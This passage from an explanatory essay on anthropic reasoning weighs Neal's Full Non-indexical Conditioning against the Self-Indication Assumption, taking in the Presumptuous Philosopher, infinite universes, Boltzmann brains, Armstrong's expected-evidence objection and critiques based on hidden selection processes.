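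Neal concedes that no plausible story about companions supports this result. In the density case, star-beings had an independent view because both theories predicted the same number of them. But a larger universe has more star-beings as well as more humans, so star-beings who use FNC will reach the same odds as humans and find them just as hard to believe. Imagining a fixed number of companions in each universe would not help either. Both theories would then predict the same number of humans living beside a companion, so a human who met one would return to even odds.

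Some cosmologists favor populous universes when comparing the possible outcomes of a single theory. Azhar and colleagues argue that each outcome should count in proportion to the number of observers in it who share your subjective state, meaning everything you believe about yourself and your surroundings. Neal gives two reasons for leaving open whether the same weighting should decide between rival theories.

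Neal doubts that anyone can say how plausible the theories were beforehand. We can judge theories about where eels spawn because we know about other fish and ocean currents. That knowledge rests on inborn biases, which we have some reason to trust in earthly matters because they were shaped by natural selection. But natural selection would not have given us good biases about the shape of the universe. Suppose space is a flat torus under theory A and a sphere under theory B, and the torus must have a trillion times the volume. It would be arbitrary to consider the sphere a trillion times more likely in advance, but Neal thinks equal prior probabilities would be just as arbitrary.

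Bostrom and Ćirković would answer that their story stipulates theoretical reasons for roughly equal probabilities, and that a hypothetical case can test a rule whatever our real situation is. The conclusion also stays extreme if you are unsure of the starting odds. If you think a half and one in a trillion are equally reasonable starting probabilities for A, their average is about a quarter, and FNC still raises A's odds to more than 300 billion to one. Neal's point therefore helps only if it is a reason to assign no probabilities at all. Neal allows an exception when two theories share the same physical laws and differ only in how their consequences were calculated, since we have experience of judging approximations. But that exception would let the unchecked calculation back in, this time of the size of the universe, with no contact between species to limit the answer.

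Olum suggests giving each theory a prior probability inversely proportional to the size of the universe it implies. Theory A would then start out a trillion times less likely than B, and FNC would make the two equally likely. Olum supports the idea with the example of a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises ten tomorrow. You would probably refuse, and you would still refuse if he promised ten million, so your trust must fall at least as fast as the promised sum grows. Ćirković replies that he would happily hand over the dollar for a chance at ten million if nothing else about the stranger seemed suspicious. The comparison is weak in any case, because the stranger, unlike a physical theory, has a motive to exaggerate.

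Bostrom and Ćirković add that scientists value economy in assumptions, and have never been very reluctant to believe in large amounts of space or matter. They also point out that a discount on size can't help when theories differ only in density. A discount on the number of observers could, but it would cancel SIA altogether. The point about density weakens Olum's defence more than Neal's, because Neal is willing to defend the preference for denser theories. Combined with FNC, a discount on size would give him a modest answer about size without changing his answer about density. But he finds such a discount "rather contrived" and doesn't adopt it.

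Neal's other reason for withholding judgement is that supporters of B can easily overcome their disadvantage. They can propose a theory B*, which has the same physics as B but adds enough unseen universes to make a trillion in all, differing only in how random events turn out. Someone with your memories is as likely to exist on B* as on A. Adding universes that never interact with ours is inelegant, but Neal considers that a minor problem compared with odds of a trillion to one.

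This would give the physicists a reason to carry out their experiment, since the physics of B would be plausible again. But B* relies on the preference for more observers, and the original B is still disfavoured by a trillion to one. Supporters of A could also add a trillion universes to their theory and restore its advantage. As Tomasik observes, FNC favours the largest universe available unless its prior probability is low enough, and Neal has just argued that we don't know how to set such priors.

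Neal concludes only that the implications of FNC and SIA for universes of different sizes give "no clear grounds for rejecting FNC or SIA". This is weaker than Olum's acceptance of the philosopher's verdict. Neal doesn't assert that the larger universe is a trillion times more likely, though anyone who starts from even odds and follows his rule must believe it. He thought that real cosmological theories predicting different finite sizes might make the question clearer, but in 2006 he knew of none, and most theories at the time favoured an infinite universe.

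## What are the main objections, and how well are they answered?

Neal found no clear grounds for rejecting FNC, but only after suspending judgement about the size of the universe and ignoring exact duplicates. Critics can challenge both choices. They also object that followers of FNC can foresee changes in their own beliefs, and that the rule still relies on the kind of random draw Neal wanted to avoid.

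### Does the verdict refute the rule?

Bostrom and Ćirković think odds of a trillion to one are enough to discredit SIA, and FNC gives the same odds. Some defenders of SIA accept this result for the sake of a simple theory. They compare it to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, that enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Few philosophers like that conclusion, but it follows from adding up the value of lives, and theories designed to avoid it have strange consequences of their own. The same defence is available for FNC, which is arguably simpler than SIA because it needs no reference class. But the defence is weaker for FNC if it fails in cases that SIA can handle.

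Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that rejecting SIA has worse consequences than accepting it, because every alternative leads to conclusions like that of the Doomsday Argument. In one example, a device will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. Suppose that this is the only serious danger, and that humanity will total 10¹¹ people if the device goes off and 10¹⁷ if it doesn't. Someone among the first 10¹¹ who rejects SIA should then put the odds at about 20,000 to 1 in favor of 47. FNC, however, leaves the chance at 1 in 50, since it blocks the Doomsday Argument as SIA does.

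Adelstein argues that FNC can let someone's confidence in a large population rise but not fall, a pattern he thinks illegitimate and calls "heads I win, tails we're even". Suppose Adam wakes up knowing almost nothing, not even that he is the first human. He thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants and that there will be 10 billion people in all. If his memories are so meagre that anyone might share them, FNC gives even odds, since someone is certain to have them either way. When a voice tells him that he is the first human, the odds stay even, because the first human would hear this in either case. But if the voice had told him that he came later, he would have become certain that the first human had descendants. SIA avoids this pattern by starting at 10 billion to 1 in favour of the larger population and returning to even odds when Adam learns that he is first.

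Adelstein also defends the philosopher's verdict directly. In one example, either all of an enormous number of eggs will hatch into people, or only a few million will. If you hatch, you can reasonably conclude that they probably all did. FNC supports the same conclusion, but both hypotheses start with the same eggs and differ only in how many hatch. This makes the example similar to theories that differ in the density of observers, where Neal already sides with the philosopher. A larger universe, however, would start with more eggs. The example supports the verdict about size only if people who never exist are like unhatched eggs, which opponents of SIA deny.

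A more modest defence is that nobody should be certain of SIA. Adelstein, who cites Joe Carlsmith for the same point, says that the philosopher should therefore take experiments seriously. Defenders of FNC can give the same reply. Suppose you are 95 per cent confident in FNC and give the other 5 per cent to SSA, which treats the two universes as equally likely. Your odds for the larger universe are then only 39 to 1. If an experiment with an error rate of one in a million favours the smaller universe, you should now favour it too, by about 26,000 to 1. The result was so improbable under FNC that it counts heavily against FNC itself.

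Some people will object that this calculation treats a rule of reasoning as a hypothesis that an experiment can test. The calculation does show how someone could find FNC persuasive and still want the physicists to go ahead with the experiment. But it doesn't justify the odds that FNC implies, so anyone who finds those odds absurd still has a reason to reject the rule.

### What happens in an infinite universe?

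Many cosmologists think the early universe went through inflation, a period of extremely rapid expansion, and most theories of inflation imply an infinite universe. Neal accepts that such a universe would contain every possible observer infinitely many times. Someone would have your memories whatever else was true, so FNC could never change the odds between theories, and you could not even learn from an ordinary experiment using FNC.

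Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, consider two rival theories about an electron. One gives it a tiny probability of being measured as spin up, and the other gives it the same tiny probability of being measured as spin down. A single measurement should be enough to decide between them. But if enough laboratories perform it, both results will occur somewhere whichever theory is true, so learning that someone saw spin up doesn't show which theory is true. They say that the approach of the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki has this problem and "would put an end to experimental science".

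In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) argued that we have no evidence that a random process selected us, so all we know is that our data exist somewhere. They were worried about the opposite mistake, which is to count against a theory the large number of other observers it predicts. Suppose one theory says Jupiter is lifeless and another says it has far more inhabitants than Earth. If we assume we are typical of all observers in the solar system, the fact that we are human counts strongly against the second theory before anyone has looked for Jovians. FNC avoids this mistake, as it does with intelligent bacteria.

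Garriga and Vilenkin (2007) reply in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* that we should treat ourselves as typical unless we have evidence to the contrary, and that SIA can cancel the bias against Jovians. Their preferred group is everyone who has exactly the information you have before an experiment. The probability of each result is the fraction of this group who see it. Few members see spin up if the first theory is true, so seeing it is evidence against that theory even in an infinite universe. They note that Neal also proposed using all of an observer's information, but for a universe small enough that only one person has it.

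Their solution requires you to regard yourself as a random member of the group, which conflicts with FNC's main principle. It also requires a way to calculate fractions of an infinite group, and different methods give different answers. Cosmologists call this the measure problem.

Assuming that you are a random pick from among your exact duplicates would not be enough to make your observation informative either. Srednicki and Hartle later proposed testing each theory together with an assumption about which observer we are, which they call a xerographic distribution. In their model of red and blue cycles, if you are equally likely to be any observer with your exact data, the probability of your observation remains close to 1 on every theory. The observation becomes informative only if the group also includes observers who might have seen something else.

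Neal's interim answer is to ignore infinity, as everyone does in daily life. He doubts that conclusions about our own neighbourhood could depend on whether the universe is infinite or only unimaginably vast. Even an immortal who received news from ever more distant regions would have to store it, and the additional memories would make duplicates of that observer even rarer.

This advice works well for local questions. If you count only observers within some enormous but finite region, the chance that one of them remembers your laboratory result is proportional to the region's size on both theories, so the size cancels and you can learn from the experiment as usual. The method also works for theories that differ only in density. But you can't use it to compare theories that differ in size, because the philosopher's preference for the larger universe disappears if you cut both universes off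 at the same distance and returns if you count all of each.

Ignoring the possibility of an infinite universe, as Neal has to, is also not a neutral choice for someone who follows FNC, because FNC favours that hypothesis most. On Neal's estimate of the number of possible memories, a universe with 10⁴² observers has a chance of about 10^−29,999,999,958 of containing someone with your memories. An infinite universe of the kind he describes is certain to contain such a person. FNC will therefore make you almost sure that the universe is infinite, unless your initial probability for that was smaller than 10^−29,999,999,958. Once you are almost sure, you will learn nothing more by applying FNC.

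A reader's comment on Stuart Armstrong's online essay *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* takes this further, arguing that FNC leads us to believe in an infinite soup of random noise, because that is the simplest hypothesis on which our data are certain to occur. The noise would occasionally form Boltzmann brains, observers who arise by chance with false memories. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, argues against theories in which such observers predominate. If you believed one, you would have to conclude that your knowledge of physics was probably a random fluctuation, and you would lose your reason for believing the theory. Carroll recommends giving such theories a prior probability of zero, or very close to it. Under FNC, the prior would have to be zero or almost unimaginably small. Carroll's argument also doesn't exclude an infinite universe in which most observers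 are ordinary.

SIA has a related problem with infinite universes. It favors an infinite universe over a finite one without limit, but comparing two infinite universes requires dividing infinity by infinity, which is undefined. FNC divides 1 by 1, so its answer is defined but favors neither universe. If cosmologists solved the measure problem, SIA could compare infinite universes by the relative frequency of observers, while FNC would still give odds of 1. Adelstein welcomes SIA's implication that every possible person exists, and points out that some philosophers already believe this for other reasons.

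### Can you predict your own change of mind?

Armstrong argues that FNC violates conservation of expected evidence, the principle that if you know you will come to hold a belief whatever the future evidence turns out to be, you should hold it already. In his example, a coin toss determines how many identical copies of you exist. Suppose there is one copy after heads and 1,000 after tails, and each copy then sees its own sequence of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table shows how the FNC odds depend on the number of bits each copy remembers.

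| Bits remembered | Someone has your bits after heads | Someone has your bits after tails | FNC odds of tails over heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | almost 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.624 | about 639 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | about 0.00095 | about 1,000 |

Every sequence of a given length gives the same odds, so you know from the start that 20 bits will make you nearly certain of tails. If you then forget all but one bit, the odds of tails fall to 2 to 1. Such changes can cost you money. Before seeing any bits, you should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin landed heads. After seeing 20 bits, you should be willing to sell the ticket for about a tenth of a cent. Every copy who makes both trades loses almost 50 cents, however the coin landed.

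Armstrong makes a parallel objection to SIA. In his example, a coin has landed, and you will be duplicated immediately if it was tails or after a minute if it was heads. During that minute, SIA makes tails twice as likely as heads, because tails has already produced two of you. Afterwards there are two of you in either case, so heads and tails are equally likely. One reader replied that duplication destroys information, since someone who knew they were the original can no longer be sure of it. Others were willing to give up the principle when there are several copies of an observer. Armstrong concludes that anthropic probability isn't a coherent concept and that decision theory should deal with such cases.

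The reply about lost information doesn't defend FNC in the example with random bits. All the copies exist from the beginning, and they gain memories and lose none while FNC's odds rise to 1,000 to 1. SIA gives 1,000 to 1 throughout, so on this point FNC does worse than the rule it was supposed to improve on.

Neal's exclusion of duplicates avoids the problem in practice. Real people in separate rooms would differ from the start, so FNC would give odds of almost exactly 1,000 to 1 before anyone saw a bit. He also warns against thought experiments with fantastic assumptions. In John Searle's Chinese Room argument, for example, someone memorises and runs a computer program for answering questions in Chinese. Critics of machine understanding judge this person by what ordinary human minds are like, but Neal objects that the person would need at least a billion times our speed and memory. Armstrong's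 example, however, assumes only that the copies are identical and then applies the formula for FNC. It doesn't rely on facts about ordinary people, so the inconsistency is a real defect of FNC as a general theory.

The defect can affect the Presumptuous Philosopher too. Suppose both theories predict finite universes so large that each almost certainly contains duplicates of you. FNC then gives the two theories even odds at first. But every new memory makes your exact state rarer, and if you could acquire enough of them, the smaller universe would eventually be unlikely to contain anyone like you. You would know in advance that you would come to favour the larger one. This doesn't happen at the sizes Neal considers, because the odds already favour the larger universe by a trillion to one and stay there.

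### Is there a hidden random draw?

Neal rejects the idea that you are a randomly selected observer, but critics say FNC assumes a selection process anyway. They illustrate this with a puzzle. You ask a couple with two children to bring a son if they have one, and a boy arrives. The probability that both children are boys is 1/3, and it stays at 1/3 when he says he was born on a Wednesday, because he had to be born on some day. If you had asked for a son born on a Wednesday, his arrival would have raised the probability to 13/27, because a couple with two boys has two chances of meeting your request.

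In both cases you learn that the couple has a son born on a Wednesday, but what you should conclude depends on how you learned it. The critics say FNC treats your memories like the more specific request, as if someone had described them in advance, searched the universe and found a match. In fact, you woke up with those memories without anyone having searched for them.

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, likewise traces anthropic puzzles to unspecified selection processes. If a forest contains one pack of either five or ten wolves, and someone was bound to show you a wolf, you learn nothing about the size of the pack from seeing it. If both packs live there and you spot a wolf at random, it is twice as likely to come from the larger one. Burock compares the Presumptuous Philosopher to the forest with a single pack. He adds that the story is just as implausible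 with marbles in place of observers, since physicists shouldn't conclude from a marble in the room that the universe contains a trillion times more marbles.

FNC can handle the examples themselves. Your memories include what you asked the couple, so the rule gives 1/3 after the general request and 13/27 after the specific one. It also gives the right answer about the wolves, because it uses the probability that you would see that wolf, rather than the probability that the wolf would exist. Neal recognises the danger himself, and says that in his recruitment example the sequence of heads and tails a subject happens to record is no evidence about the number of subjects.

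The disagreement is therefore about your own existence, where you have no memory of a selection process. The critics' comparison works if you were bound to be one of the observers, whatever memories you ended up with. Neal would say this brings back the "essences" he sees no reason to believe in. On his view, there was a chance that a person with your memories would come to exist, but there was no "you" beforehand to be given one set of memories or another.

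Lacki (2023), in *The Noonday argument*, offers a way to keep self-selection out of physics without discarding indexical information. His framework, Weighted Fine Graining, compares theories through detailed descriptions of the physical world. Facts about which observer you are affect only how much weight you give to several provisional assessments of the theories. Lacki rejects both the Doomsday Argument and the confidence in huge populations that follows from SIA. One can therefore share Neal's suspicion of random sampling without accepting FNC.

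The physicist Don Page says in *Typicality Defended* (2007), a reply to Hartle and Srednicki, that the probabilities a theory gives to all possible sets of data should add up to one. FNC instead uses the chance that someone has each possible set of memories. If duplicates are rare, these chances add up to roughly the number of observers, which is about 10¹³ for theory A and 10 for theory B if each species supplies one observer. Dividing each theory's probabilities by its total would reduce A's trillion-to-one advantage to even odds.

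Neal could answer that these probabilities need not add up to one, because many people with different memories can exist at the same time. That is correct if the evidence is that someone has your memories, but wrong if the evidence is that you have these memories rather than some others, since you can have only one complete set. What FNC implies about the Presumptuous Philosopher depends on which description of the evidence is right, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.
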